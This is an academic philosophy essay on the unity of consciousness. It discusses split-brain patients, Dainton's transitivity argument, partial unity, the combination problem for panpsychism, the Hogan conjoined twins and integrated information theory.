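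Evidence from the brain might help us tell whether the patient has one fear or two. Callosotomy leaves the connections beneath the cortex intact, and many researchers think that emotion depends on regions there, which suggests a single fear. Elizabeth Schechter replies that emotional experience also involves other areas. If doctors could dampen the emotional areas of the right cortex, and the fear then faded from what the patient did with her left hand but not from what she said, that would be some evidence that she had had two fears. But finding a single process deep in the brain would not prove that she had one fear, since one process might sustain two experiences.

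### Dainton's argument for transitivity

Dainton thinks we can rule out a shared fear, at least tentatively, by considering what co-presence is like. Applied to Ann, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When her ache is co-present with her sight of the street, the two are fused into a single unit of experience, though each keeps its own character.
2. Every part of the ache is then co-present with every part of the sight, and all to the same degree.
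3. So a third experience cannot join the ache without also joining the sight.
4. So if the song is co-present with the ache, it is co-present with the sight too.

He illustrates the second step with a large grey circle on a white wall. The left and right edges of the circle are just as co-present as two regions that touch. The parts of the visual field are together because each is co-present with all the others, and there is no point outside the field from which someone looks at the whole.

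This argument removes one familiar reason why a relation might fail to be transitive. Being next door is not transitive because the middle house in a row of three has two sides, and each neighbour is next to a different one. On Dainton's account, an experience has no side that faces away from the experiences it is co-present with. But transitivity can fail without sides or parts, since friendship holds between whole people, yet a friend of your friend may be a stranger to you. Dainton could reply that friendship, unlike co-presence, does not fuse people. But if "fused" means only "co-present", step 3 does not follow, and if it means that anything joined to one must be joined to the other, step 1 already assumes that co-presence is transitive.

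The argument also has trouble with experiences at different times. Dainton accepts that co-presence is not transitive across time. In a quick run of three notes, a listener may experience the first note running into the second and the second into the third, without experiencing the first and third together. If the second note can be fused with both neighbours without fusing them to each other, we need to know why the same could not happen at a single moment. Dainton could say that the first note joins only the beginning of the second, and the third note only its end. But if the listener experiences the beginning and end of the second note together, each experience in the series is still co-present with the next, while the first and last are not co-present.

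### Trying to imagine partial unity

Dainton describes two conditions that brain surgery might leave someone in. In one, the centre of her visual field is co-present with both the left side and the right side, but the two sides are not co-present with each other. In the other, her thoughts, emotions and bodily sensations are co-present with both what she sees and what she hears, but what she sees is not co-present with what she hears.

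Partial unity is very hard to imagine. We can imagine seeing a street while feeling an ache, and then hearing a song while feeling the same ache. But as soon as we imagine all three at once, we imagine them together. Dainton admits that this may show only how imagination works, and does not treat it as proof that partial unity is impossible.

A stronger objection is that nothing would count as imagining what partial unity is like. Schechter (2014) responds in *Partial Unity of Consciousness* that the same is true of two separate streams of consciousness. There is no single point of view from which to imagine having both, so the objection would rule out every account of split-brain patients except one on which they have a single unified stream. She thinks we should not reject the other accounts without looking at the evidence.

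We can imagine two separate streams one after the other, but we can do the same with the overlapping perspectives of a partially unified patient, by imagining TAX with the fear and then ABLE with the fear. Imagining these perspectives in turn leaves out that the fear is the *same* one, just as imagining two streams in turn leaves out that they are separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that if partial unity is possible, we should expect to fail to imagine it, since a partially unified person has no complete perspective for us to imagine.

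### What split-brain patients can and cannot do

Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga discovered many of the effects of callosotomy in the 1960s. In a typical finding, which Fernandez (2025) describes in *New findings in split-brain science*, a patient holds a comb in her left hand with her eyes closed. She cannot say what it is, but if someone asks her to use it, she runs it through her hair.

Outside the laboratory, these patients seem ordinary and say they feel unchanged, although nobody has systematically observed their everyday behaviour in much detail, according to the review *Split-Brain*. In daily life, they can also move their eyes or pass an object from one hand to the other, so both hemispheres often receive the same information.

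In *Split brain*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) also questioned the standard description of the laboratory results. They tested two patients whose surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum. As earlier work would predict, the patients could not compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. But whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, they could report whether a stimulus was present anywhere in the visual field, and could identify and locate it much better than chance. At a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Edward de Haan reported that this was also true when the patients were highly confident. He concluded that the surgery splits visual perception but does not necessarily create two conscious agents.

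Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) think cross-cueing could explain these results. In cross-cueing, one hemisphere produces a signal that the other picks up, for instance by making the head move slightly. A patient could also let both hemispheres see a stimulus by glancing towards it. At the same symposium, Michael Miller reported that he gave some newer patients a version of Pinto's task while tracking their eyes and found no sign of unified control. His abstract gives no figures, so it is hard to say how strong this evidence is.

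### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four of these newer patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them (NR, TJ and LJ). In the fourth, BT, they had left about one centimetre of the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum.

The researchers compared tasks that a patient could do with one hemisphere and tasks that required information to cross from one to the other. For example, they touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked him to indicate the spot on the same hand or the matching spot on the other hand. They also held up fingers on one side of his view and asked how many there were, and gave him objects to name by touch. The patients gave these numbers of correct answers:

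| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a touch, same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Locate a touch, other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Count fingers seen on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| Count fingers seen on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

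BT did well on every task, although the researchers had expected only visual information to cross between his hemispheres. The other three patients mostly failed when information had to cross. TJ's results for touch are the clearest, since her 4 correct answers out of 30 are below the 25% expected from guessing. Several other results rest on very few trials. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, and Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because it is not statistically distinguishable from guessing, but five trials are too few to show that he was guessing.

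TJ said that she felt nothing in her left hand when it held an object, though she could use that hand to locate touches on it. She struggled to copy a pattern of coloured blocks with her right hand and said that something was wrong with her vision. She then completed most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. If one hemisphere had an experience that the other lacked, the hemisphere that spoke seemed unaware of this.

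Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, studied brain activity in a larger group from the same project. They scanned four patients with complete cuts and two with partial cuts at rest, and compared the scans with existing data from 100 healthy adults, as Petrova (2025) reports in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. Activity in the two hemispheres was much less coordinated after a complete cut than in healthy people, but coordination was nearly normal after a partial cut, even in BT.

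The hemispheres can show coordinated activity without communicating. A conference abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2024) reports that visual activity in disconnected hemispheres was somewhat coordinated when patients' eyes were open, but not when they were closed. The two hemispheres may simply have been responding to the same scene. This makes duplicate experiences more plausible, at least for things both hemispheres perceive.

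### Does unity end suddenly?

Dainton discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Lockwood in which surgeons cut the connections between a conscious patient's hemispheres a few at a time. If the patient begins with one stream of consciousness and ends with two, we might expect a period of partial unity in between.

Christof Koch, who also spoke at the 2026 symposium, defends integrated information theory, on which this would not happen. On this theory, the physical basis of an experience is the system whose parts are most strongly integrated by cause and effect. As the surgeon cuts, the integration of the whole cortex decreases, and at some point it falls below that of a single hemisphere. One mind then becomes two, although the surgeon has cut only a few more fibres. Koch thinks BT supports this prediction, because BT lost most of his corpus callosum but still seems to have one mind.

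However, the researchers tested BT about six years after his surgery, by which time his brain could have rerouted signals through the remaining fibres. Bekir and colleagues also mention patients with a similar remnant who had selective problems in tests within months of surgery. These cases suggest that integration can fail in some respects and not others, as we might expect if unity breaks down gradually. But experience could still change suddenly while integration declines gradually, much as water cools gradually before it freezes.

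### Two streams, one stream or an overlap

Philosophers have proposed three main models of split-brain consciousness, which give different accounts of what happens when the patient sees TAX and ABLE.

On the *two-stream model*, the patient has both experiences, but in separate streams, one in each hemisphere. The model predicts that both hemispheres can be conscious at the same moment, and that she never feels a contrast between something in one stream and something in the other. It also predicts that whatever seems common to both, such as fear, actually occurs twice. Defenders explain the patient's ordinary behaviour by pointing out that the streams usually have very similar contents. It is harder to explain why patients rarely notice any conflict between what their hemispheres are doing.

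The *switch model*, which Bayne defends, allows only one stream, which moves between the hemispheres as attention moves. The patient experiences TAX or ABLE but not both at once, and her fear is co-present with whichever word she is experiencing. This preserves both transitivity and the unity thesis. The model predicts that one hemisphere should lose consciousness when the other takes control, and there is some evidence that this happens. Hill objects that attention to one place mostly reduces attention to nearby places on the same side of the visual field, whereas Bayne's model requires the two sides to compete. If a patient wrote "TAX" while saying "ABLE", Bayne would probably have to say that she produced one of the words without being conscious of it.

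According to the *partial-unity model*, she experiences both words at once, and a single fear is co-present with each. This model explains most naturally why some information is available to both hemispheres and some is not. It also allows for degrees, so a patient's two perspectives could share more experiences at home than in an experiment. But this flexibility makes the model hard to test, because almost any mixture of success and failure fits some degree of partial unity unless we can independently tell which experiences the two perspectives share.

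Others, such as Hurley and Tye, hold a mixed view, on which patients have two streams in demanding conditions and one the rest of the time. They have to explain how the number of streams can change when the cut in the brain does not. Hurley answers that the patient's movements, and the perceptions that result from them, can help unify the hemispheres from outside the brain.

TJ's failures with touch fit all three models, since on any of them information about a touch on one hand may not reach the hemisphere that controls the other hand. Pinto's results would be more of a problem for the two-stream model if cross-cueing and eye movements do not explain them. But they need not favour a fully unified consciousness, because a patient who can report each of two pictures but cannot compare them might have two visual experiences that are each co-present with her intention to answer but not with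 each other.

### Why performance does not settle the matter

All of these tests measure access unity, which can fail to be transitive. A patient might be able to use her fear together with TAX and together with ABLE, but not the two words together. The partial-unity model explains this by a shared fear, the two-stream model by two fears, and the switch model by a change in which word she experiences. Better measurements of what the patient can do might not show which explanation is right.

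Bayne and Chalmers once argued that split-brain patients might be fully unified despite their failures of access, just as Sperling's participants may have experienced more letters than they could report. Bayne later gave up this position, partly because failures of access are the best behavioural evidence of disunity. The comparison with Sperling is also imperfect. His participants could report any row that a tone cued, so all the rows seem to have been available to one system that could not handle them all at once. In the split-brain case, TAX and ABLE seem to go to different systems.

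Success at combining information can also be misleading. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, DDC, who was very bad at matching a stimulus on the left with one on the right but felt very confident about his answers. When the task forced him to work deliberately and in sequence, he could combine information from the two sides. The researchers attribute this to a slow, conscious process. But people can combine things in sequence without experiencing them together, as when someone reads one number, remembers it and adds it to the next.

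Patients' own reports can't settle the question either. Dainton imagines a man who claims that his sight and hearing are no longer co-present. If the claim is true, he cannot attend to both at once, so when he introspects what he sees, he finds nothing he hears, and vice versa. He therefore can't have discovered his partial unity by introspection, and must have inferred it from something else, such as his mistakes in an experiment. Similarly, patients who say that they feel unchanged do not refute partial unity, because each perspective might seem complete.

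### How many subjects have the fear?

Although Schechter thinks we can make sense of partial unity, she has a separate argument against it. She thinks split-brain patients have two streams and usually contain two subjects. If so, E1 belongs to one subject and E2 to the other, and a single fear co-present with both would have to belong to both subjects. But Schechter thinks an experience's identity depends partly on who has it, so one fear cannot have two subjects, and the patient must have two fears.

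This argument needs a reason, independent of the structure of the patient's experience, to count her as two subjects. If the reason is only that she has two perspectives, a defender of partial unity can reply that a single subject may have two overlapping perspectives. A better reason would be that each hemisphere perceives, reasons and acts largely by itself. But then patients whose hemispheres share more information would be less clearly two subjects, and partial unity is most plausible in these patients.

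If we count one subject, Bayne's way of counting experiences leads to the opposite result, because one subject cannot have two exactly similar fears at once. If E1 and E2 occur at the same time and the patient feels afraid in both perspectives, they must share a single fear. She is then partially unified, unless E1 and E2 are themselves co-present. Bayne avoids this by denying that E1 and E2 occur at the same time. Whether there is one fear or two therefore seems to depend partly on how we count subjects.

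The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that even two subjects might share an experience. If a subject depends on physical processes, two subjects could depend on some of the same ones, and those shared processes might be enough to produce a single experience, such as a fear. Schechter would need to explain why that fear could not belong to both subjects.

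## Can experiences of different subjects be co-present?

Some philosophers think two subjects could share a fear in a split brain. If they did, one subject's fear would be co-present with something that only the other experienced. Many philosophers would reject this because of William James's example of twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence, while nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

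### What the twelve men might show

James made the same point about a hundred feelings. If we packed them together, each would remain the feeling it was, and any consciousness of the whole group would be a 101st feeling. The hundred might cause it, but they could not be parts of it.

This could be a claim about experiences, that they cannot combine into a larger experience and remain distinct, or a claim about subjects, that twelve of them cannot make up a thirteenth. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, since Ann's visual and auditory experiences might be parts of one experience although no subject is ever part of another.

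In *The Real Combination Problem*, Coleman (2014) thinks that only combining subjects poses a serious difficulty. He compares experienced qualities to patches of paint that make up a picture, or to flavours that blend in a meal. The picture is the better comparison, because its patches stay distinct, as Ann's sight and hearing do. Paints mix before anyone sees them, but James asked why, if feelings could mix too, nobody can make a feeling of yellow out of feelings of green and red.

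James's reason for his conclusion is less persuasive than his example of the twelve men. Goff points out in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem* that James denied that *anything* combines. For James, water is just hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, and its new properties are only the atoms' effects on other things. Most people who find the example convincing think that atoms do combine to form water, so they need a reason to think that minds are different.

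The question is especially pressing for panpsychists, who think that basic physical things such as electrons have experiences. Many of them hold this view because they cannot see how matter without consciousness could produce a conscious person. According to one version, constitutive panpsychism, a person's experience is made up of the experiences of the particles in her brain. But if we can't see how tiny subjects could make up a person either, the theory has a gap much like the one it was meant to close, a difficulty known as the combination problem. Roelofs (2020) says that constitutive panpsychists have to explain human consciousness better than physicalists do, and that critics think they have not.

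### Goff's missing relation

Goff states the problem roughly as follows:

1. We can conceive of any group of subjects, with the experiences they have, existing without any further subject.
2. If we completely understand what we are conceiving of, and careful reflection reveals no contradiction in it, then it is possible.
3. We do completely understand what we are conceiving of here, because having an experience reveals what it is to have an experience of that kind.
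4. So any group of subjects, with their experiences, could exist without any further subject.
5. So subjects and their experiences cannot account for a further subject.

Goff thinks we can also conceive of Lego bricks stacked in the shape of a tower without there being a tower. But a Lego brick is made of a plastic whose atomic structure we can't discover just by thinking about bricks. Because we don't completely understand what we are conceiving of, step 2 does not apply, and we cannot conclude that such a stack could exist without a tower.

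Goff accepts the argument up to step 4, but that step doesn't specify how the subjects are related. Engine parts scattered across a garage floor don't make up an engine. Likewise, several subjects might produce a further subject only when they stand in a certain relation, which Goff calls phenomenal bonding.

He admits that we do not know what this relation is like. Physics describes only mathematical and causal structure, and each person can introspect only one subject, so nobody has observed a relation between two subjects as subjects. For now, we can only think of bonding as whatever relation makes subjects produce a further subject. Revonsuo complained that "co-consciousness" merely labels what we want to understand, and that complaint applies more strongly to "bonding", since people are at least familiar with co-presence.

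We would also need to know which subjects are bonded. If all of them are, then your nose, Goff's teeth and the planet Venus contain particles that together produce a subject. If only the particles in an organism are bonded, there will be borderline cases, because there is no precise moment at which a sperm and an egg become a zygote. Goff finds it hard to make sense of something being a borderline conscious subject in the way that a man can be borderline tall.

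Even if bonding exists, it may not be enough for constitutive panpsychists, who hold that a person is nothing over and above the bonded subjects. Goff distinguishes constituting something from producing it in a way that we could in principle understand. For example, if God wills that there be light, there must be light, but the light is not made of God's willing it. Goff thinks bonded subjects might produce a person in this weaker sense, but he regards the problem as insoluble for constitutive panpsychists.

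### Could co-presence be the relation?

Miller wanted to provide a positive concept of Goff's bonding relation, and argued that the relation could be co-presence. Two subjects would then be bonded when an experience of one is co-present with an experience of the other. Everyone knows from their own case what co-presence is, so bonding would be less mysterious.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines two states as co-present when there is something it is like "for the subject" to be in both. If Ann's sight were co-present with Ben's hearing in this sense, some subject would have to have both. Co-presence may then seem to presuppose the subject that bonding was supposed to explain.

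But guaranteeing a subject is different from presupposing one. A wedding guarantees a married couple, but the couple does not have to be married beforehand. Bonding is supposed to guarantee a further subject, so co-presence is not ruled out just because it would guarantee one. The objection still succeeds if experiences are co-present *because* one subject has them, as Peacocke thinks, since co-presence would then presuppose that subject. If co-presence is basic, as Dainton thinks, the further subject could exist because of it.

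A harder question is whether Ann's sight could also belong to this further subject. Roelofs considers an argument that it could not, which we can apply to Ann and Ben:

1. Suppose Ann's sight is co-present with Ben's hearing.
2. Then some larger experience includes both.
3. Every experience has a subject, so someone has the larger experience.
4. Whoever has it also has the sight and the hearing.
5. No experience belongs to more than one subject.
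6. So this someone is identical to both Ann and Ben, which is impossible because they are two people.

Roelofs rejects step 5, which Dainton finds plausible. He points out that a whole often shares its properties with its parts. If a car's roof is scratched, the car is scratched too, but there is only one scratch. If someone's head, torso and four limbs each weigh 10 kilograms, a scale will show 60 kilograms, not 120, even though she and all her parts are on it. An experience could similarly belong both to a subject and to a larger subject that includes the first. Roelofs still accepts a weaker rule, that subjects with no parts in common cannot share an experience.

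On this account, if transmitters in their brains made Ann's sight co-present with Ben's hearing, the pair, or some larger group that included them, would also become a conscious subject. Roelofs's view is therefore less radical than it first sounds, because co-present experiences would still have a subject in common. Roelofs denies only that this subject must be the sole owner of either experience.

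The scratch and scale examples show that one state can belong to two things, but not that an experience can, because an experience is a way things are *for* whoever has it. We need to know whether a state could be the way things are for Ann and also part of the way things are for a larger subject.

### Red, Blue and the subject they make up

Coleman argues that the combination of subjects is incoherent. Shani and Williams (2025), in *The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, observe that this is the modally stronger of two ways philosophers interpret the combination problem. On the weaker interpretation, which Goff's argument uses, we cannot deduce the facts about large-scale experiences from the facts about small-scale ones by reasoning alone.

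His model of combination is a water molecule, whose atoms alter one another but continue to exist. Suppose that one subject, Red, experiences only red, and another, Blue, experiences only blue. If they combine, both must survive, and there must also be a third subject with a single point of view. Coleman calls this subject Ub and allows that Ub might experience both colours, perhaps as stripes. The argument then runs as follows:

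1. Red's point of view consists in experiencing red and nothing else, and Blue's in experiencing blue and nothing else.
2. If both points of view were parts of Ub's, Ub would experience red and nothing else and also, at the same time, blue and nothing else.
3. But Ub experiences red and blue together.
4. So Red's and Blue's points of view are not parts of Ub's, even if the colours they experience are.

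"Experience excludes, as well as includes," Coleman writes. But "red and nothing else" is ambiguous. It might mean only that Red experiences red and does not experience anything else, or it might mean that the red seems to Red to shut out every other colour. Roelofs points out that the argument needs the second meaning, while the description of Red supports only the first. The first can be true without the second. Ann, for example, cannot hear the high-pitched calls of the bats above her street, but the street does not seem to her to exclude them.

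On the first meaning, step 2 is false. As Roelofs says, part of a house can be free of asbestos when the whole house is not. Coleman could reply that a point of view, unlike a room, is defined by its limits, so that what it is like to be Red is red *and that is all*. But those limits can be relative to a subject, since the same experience could be everything Red experiences and only part of what Ub experiences. In that case, the fact that Red experiences only red does not mean that the experience must occur without blue.

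Coleman also argues that Red's point of view was never part of Ub's, because Ub would not notice if Red disappeared and the redness remained. By contrast, removing a hydrogen atom destroys a water molecule. This comparison is unfair, because removing the atom would make no difference to the water either if everything it contributed stayed behind.

Coleman expects the objection that the redness would disappear with Red. He replies that this would show only that Red's *content* was part of Ub's, since Ub would also lose the redness if Red survived in a state of pure awareness with no content. This reply treats a point of view as separate from what the subject experiences. Such a point of view is much like the characterless awareness that Moore claimed to find in his sensation of blue, and Dainton's doubts about that awareness apply here too. If a perspective is just a subject's experiences,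 there is nothing beyond those experiences that fails to combine.

In a harder case, Red and Blue influence each other until they and Ub all experience purple. Coleman says we cannot imagine Ub's one experience of purple as made up of two others. Roelofs agrees that there would be three subjects with three perspectives, but sees no argument that the third could not include the other two. Coleman may be right that we can't imagine this, but we also failed to imagine partial unity, and that failure was only weak evidence against it.

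Coleman himself proposes that basic physical things have qualities such as redness but are not subjects, so there are no small points of view to combine. He must then explain how redness can exist when nobody experiences it, and how such qualities come to be experienced, and experienced together, when they make up a person's mind.

### One side of a shared relation

Roelofs discusses another objection, from the philosopher P. Basile, about how experiences affect one another. A colour can look different beside another colour, and some philosophers think that the character of every experience depends in this way on the experiences it is co-present with. If so, the experience of red would have one character for Ub, who also experiences blue, and another for Red, who does not. But a single experience cannot have two characters, so Red and Ub could not share it.

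Roelofs replies that the character of an experience depends on what it is co-present with, not on what else its subject experiences. If the red is co-present with the blue, the blue affects the red's character for Red as well as for Ub. The red would then be the same for both, although only Ub would experience the blue.

This avoids the contradiction but does not explain what it would be like to be Red. Roelofs compares Red's experience to seeing a coffee cup. You see only the front, but you are aware of it as the front of something that also has a back. Red might similarly experience red as the revealed side of something whose other side belongs to someone else. The nearest everyday example may be knowing a parent or teacher so well that you constantly sense how they would react. But that sense comes from your memories of the person and could outlast their death, whereas Red's awareness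 would depend on what Blue was experiencing at the time.

Roelofs needs the same relation to hold between experiences within one subject who is fully aware of both. He suggests that each experience presents the other as not given *through this experience*, but the other can still be given in another way. Similarly, you can see the front of the cup directly while seeing its back in a mirror.

This seems too strong a requirement for ordinary co-presence. When Ann feels a twinge while hearing a melody, the twinge does not appear to be one side of something that also includes the melody. The account would be even stranger for panpsychists, who would have to suppose that each particle in a brain had some sense of what its neighbours were experiencing. Perhaps being on one side of the relation does not feel like anything in particular. Red would then experience red, with whatever changes the blue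 had made to it, without knowing that it was co-present with anything. Co-presence would still be part of what it was like to be Ub.

### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins born in Canada in October 2006, may be a real case of shared experience. According to The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self*, they have a single skull containing four cerebral hemispheres. Brain images show what seems to be a thin band of tissue between one twin's thalamus and the other's. The thalamus relays signals from most of the senses and does some early processing.

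The evidence about what the twins experience varies in quality. Their neurosurgeon carried out the most direct physiological test when they were two. He covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. He recorded a strong response from the back of Krista's brain, where vision is processed, and got the same result with the roles reversed. Dominus (2011), in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, reports that the neurosurgeon did not publish the results and that some neuroscientists consider such recordings imprecise about location. The recordings are still good evidence that signals cross between the brains, but they do not show what either girl experienced.

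Other evidence comes from observing the twins in uncontrolled conditions. Dominus, who spent five days with the family, saw Krista gulp a drink while Tatiana put a hand below her own breastbone and said "Whoa!" When Dominus tickled Tatiana's foot, which Krista could not see, Krista said, "Now do me." *A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) draws on Dominus's article and several television documentaries. It reports that Tatiana can describe what is in front of Krista's eyes while her own are covered, and that Krista can do the same for one of Tatiana's eyes. Such episodes are impressive, but documentary makers choose the most striking ones, and the twins have had years to learn each other's movements. Cochrane found no thorough first-hand report in the scientific literature.

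Family stories are even less reliable. In Dominus's article, Krista likes ketchup, and Tatiana tries to scrape the taste off her own tongue even though she isn't eating any. In Cochrane's summary of a later documentary, Tatiana likes ketchup and Krista tries to stop her eating it. The girls' tastes may have changed, or someone may have confused the twins. The twins have also said that they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests testing this by asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment. Success would show that they can communicate in some unusual way, but not that they share experiences.

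Cochrane thinks the twins probably don't have a single unified consciousness. They have different personalities and sometimes fight, and each can move some limbs that the other cannot. If there are two subjects, there are at least three ways to explain what happens when someone strokes Krista's cheek and both girls feel it.

Krista and Tatiana might share a single experience of touch. Krista would feel the touch together with her control of her left arm, and Tatiana would feel the same touch together with her control of her right arm. The touch would be co-present with both feelings of control, but those feelings would not be co-present with each other. This is the structure of partial unity, but with two subjects. Roelofs's weaker rule would also require the twins to share a part, and the band of tissue between their brains might qualify. This case does not require a third subject like Ub,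 because Krista already experiences both the touch and her control of her left arm.

Krista and Tatiana might instead have two very similar experiences with a common cause, as Ann and Ben do when they hear the same snap. The only difference from Ann and Ben's case would be that Tatiana's experience depended on signals from Krista's skin. Nothing in one girl's consciousness would then be co-present with anything in the other's.

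Or perhaps only Krista feels the touch as a sensation, and Tatiana has some kind of direct access to the fact that Krista feels it. Krista's remark during a headache, "my sister has a headache," fits this reading. But both girls then howled in pain at the same moment. When Tatiana hurt herself in a sledging accident, Krista said that it had not hurt her, although she felt it. This suggests that Krista had some kind of sensation, but it does not show whether the sensation was Tatiana's or her own.

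Cochrane thinks the two girls most likely share some experiences. He relies on the principle that particular parts of the brain produce particular conscious contents, so one local process might produce the same content for both girls. For vision, however, the neurosurgeon's explanation seems to favour two experiences. On this account, a signal from one girl's eyes splits at the thalamus, with one branch going to her own visual cortex and the other to her sister's. If the experience depends on what happens in the visual cortex, each girl has her own, and one probably sees the light a few milliseconds after the other. Pain and touch may be more likely to be shared if how they feel depends more on the thalamus, but nobody has shown that it does.

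Sharing also has to allow for differences between the girls' other experiences. Cochrane imagines them sharing the sound of a D, which one hears with an F sharp and the other with an F natural. He thinks the D could be the same experience in both chords, as long as neither F changes how it sounds. Roelofs can allow such changes, but only if they affect both girls. On this view, if the F sharp made the D sound brighter, the twin who could not hear the F sharp would hear the brighter D too. Researchers could in principle look for this effect, but two separate experiences might also produce it by influencing each other across the connection between the brains. When the girls were four, their step-grandfather told Dominus that he would accept tests they needed for their health but would not let anyone experiment on them.

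## Whether every conscious system has a common perspective

The Hogan twins' brains are unusual, but they are human brains, so the girls' experiences are probably much like other people's. We know far less about how experience is organised in an octopus, and we don't know whether a machine could have any. If every conscious system had to have a common perspective, we could be sure of one thing about such minds in advance. But this could mean at least three things:

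1. All the experiences a subject has at one time are co-present.
2. Every experience is co-present with at least one other experience.
3. Every conscious system experiences things as arranged around a single centre, as people perceive their surroundings around their bodies.

Bayne's unity thesis is the first claim. Masrour defends a version of the second, which he calls "pure extrinsic unity". The third is related to the egocentric S-thesis, according to which co-present experiences must present their objects as in one space around the perceiver's body.

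None of these claims implies either of the others. Three imaginary subjects show this, if we count each of them as one subject and suppose that each of the two brains in Crutchfield's creature has several experiences:

| Imaginary subject | All co-present? | Every experience has company? | One spatial centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgy, with three bodies and one stream of consciousness | Yes | Yes | No |
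| Crutchfield's creature, with one body and two unconnected brains | No | Yes | Yes |
| A creature that only ever sees one dot, straight ahead | Yes | No | Yes |

The claims can still support one another. If every experience is co-present with another, and co-present experiences always share an egocentric space, then nothing could be conscious without a spatial point of view. Someone who accepts the egocentric S-thesis but not Masrour's claim can allow that a creature could have only one experience, which has no location.

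### How much Bayne claims

In *The Phenomenal Field*, Bayne claims only that we have no good reason to think any human being has ever lost the unity of consciousness. Although the unity thesis begins with the word "necessarily" and covers any conscious subject, he denies that it is a conceptual or metaphysical truth, or even that the laws of nature guarantee it. He allows that new kinds of surgery might divide a stream of consciousness, and that other species might lose their unity.

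That is still an ambitious claim, because it covers dreams, hypnosis and delirium. A delirious patient may be unable to combine what she sees and hears into a coherent scene, or to use what she perceives for more than a few tasks. Bayne thinks she still has these experiences together. But his claim does not cover animals or machines with a different design.

### Experiences without company

Masrour thinks that unity is part of the nature of consciousness, but that the unity thesis is the wrong way to say so because it mentions subjects. If a subject is a being that can have beliefs and desires, the thesis is probably false, since many philosophers think that a split-brain patient is one such being with two streams of consciousness. If a subject is just a conscious perspective, the thesis is almost empty. Suppose that someone had ten experiences, no two of which were co-present. There would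 then be ten perspectives with one experience each, and all the experiences in each perspective would still be co-present.

Masrour therefore looks for a claim about experiences alone. One candidate is that the parts of any experience are co-present with each other. He accepts this but finds it uninformative, because the parts of almost anything are related by being parts of it, as a nose and eyes are parts of one face. He prefers the claim that every experience is co-present with some other experience, where neither is part of the other. This rules out "lonely" experiences, such as a pain in a creature that has no other experience.

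A total experience looks like a counterexample, because there is no experience outside it for it to be co-present with. Masrour replies that co-present experiences need not add up to a further experience, just as the mountains in a range do not add up to a further mountain. He counts one experience for each object experienced, and his tea and his mood are not a single object.

Masrour also considers an argument that co-present experiences must add up to a single larger experience. Suppose that a subject has only two experiences, which are not co-present at first and then become so. What it is like to be her has changed, although neither experience has. If only a new experience could explain this change, there must be a third experience that includes the other two. Masrour doubts that every difference in what it is like to be someone requires an extra experience. I think he is right, because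 having two experiences together can be a way of having them. Bayne's reply to Tye succeeded for the same reason. But a philosopher who believes in total experiences could adapt Masrour's claim by saying that every experience either has other experiences as parts or is co-present with something outside it. This allows total experiences but still rules out a creature whose whole experience is completely simple.

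Masrour's evidence is that he has never had a lonely experience, and that whenever he finds one experience by introspection, he finds others with it. But he would probably find this even if lonely experiences were common. To examine a pain, a person has to attend to it and usually thinks about it too. On Bayne's view a conscious thought is another experience, so examining a lonely pain would usually add a second experience alongside it.

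### A theory that requires unity but not space

Integrated information theory starts from axioms, which are properties that its defenders believe every experience has. In *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024) quote the axiom of integration, which holds that an experience is "a whole, irreducible to separate experiences". For example, the experience of a red book does not divide into an experience of red and an experience of a book. Another axiom, exclusion, is that each experience is definite, so it includes certain contents and no others.

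*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) explains how the theory then turns each axiom into a condition on physical systems. Most of the conditions are used to pick out a "complex", the set of units that supports an experience. Researchers then work out which causes and effects each group of units in the complex specifies, and how these causes and effects overlap. The theory identifies the resulting structure with the experience. A number, Φ, measures how much consciousness there is, and the shape of the structure determines what the experience is like.

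Only this shape makes an experience spatial. Grasso and colleagues describe visual space as made of "spots", regions of any size. A spot includes smaller spots and lies within larger ones. Neighbouring spots overlap, and the overlap is itself a spot. Neighbouring spots also fuse into a larger spot that contains both and nothing else. Without the overlaps, neighbouring regions would seem to be at no definite distance from each other, and without the fusions, the visual field would seem fragmented.

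Grasso and colleagues think that a grid of units produces this pattern if the connections between neighbours run both ways. In a row of such units, the group C, D and E specifies a cause and an effect that both concern C, D and E themselves, which is supposed to correspond to the way a place stays where it is. If all the connections run in one direction, the same group has its cause in D and E and its effect in C and D. They think this structure corresponds to the feeling that time flows.

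Connections in the early visual cortex resemble a two-way grid. Grasso and colleagues trace colours and smells to a different arrangement, small groups of densely connected units. Without the spatial structure, they say, colours would be superimposed on each other, more like odours, instead of looking spread out. A conscious system without a suitable grid could therefore have unified experiences that were not spatial. Phillips and Tsuchiya accordingly class the spatial character of experience as an "accidental" property, unlike integration. If the theory is correct, co-presence does not require a shared space, even if human experience is always spatial.

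However, the theory requires only that each *experience* is a single whole. An animal with two complexes would have two experiences, each unified, so the unity thesis does not follow unless we count one subject for each complex. The axiom of integration therefore looks like the claim that Masrour finds uninformative. The theory is stronger when we add exclusion, which defenders take to mean that complexes cannot overlap. No experience could then belong to two wholes, so partial unity would be impossible.

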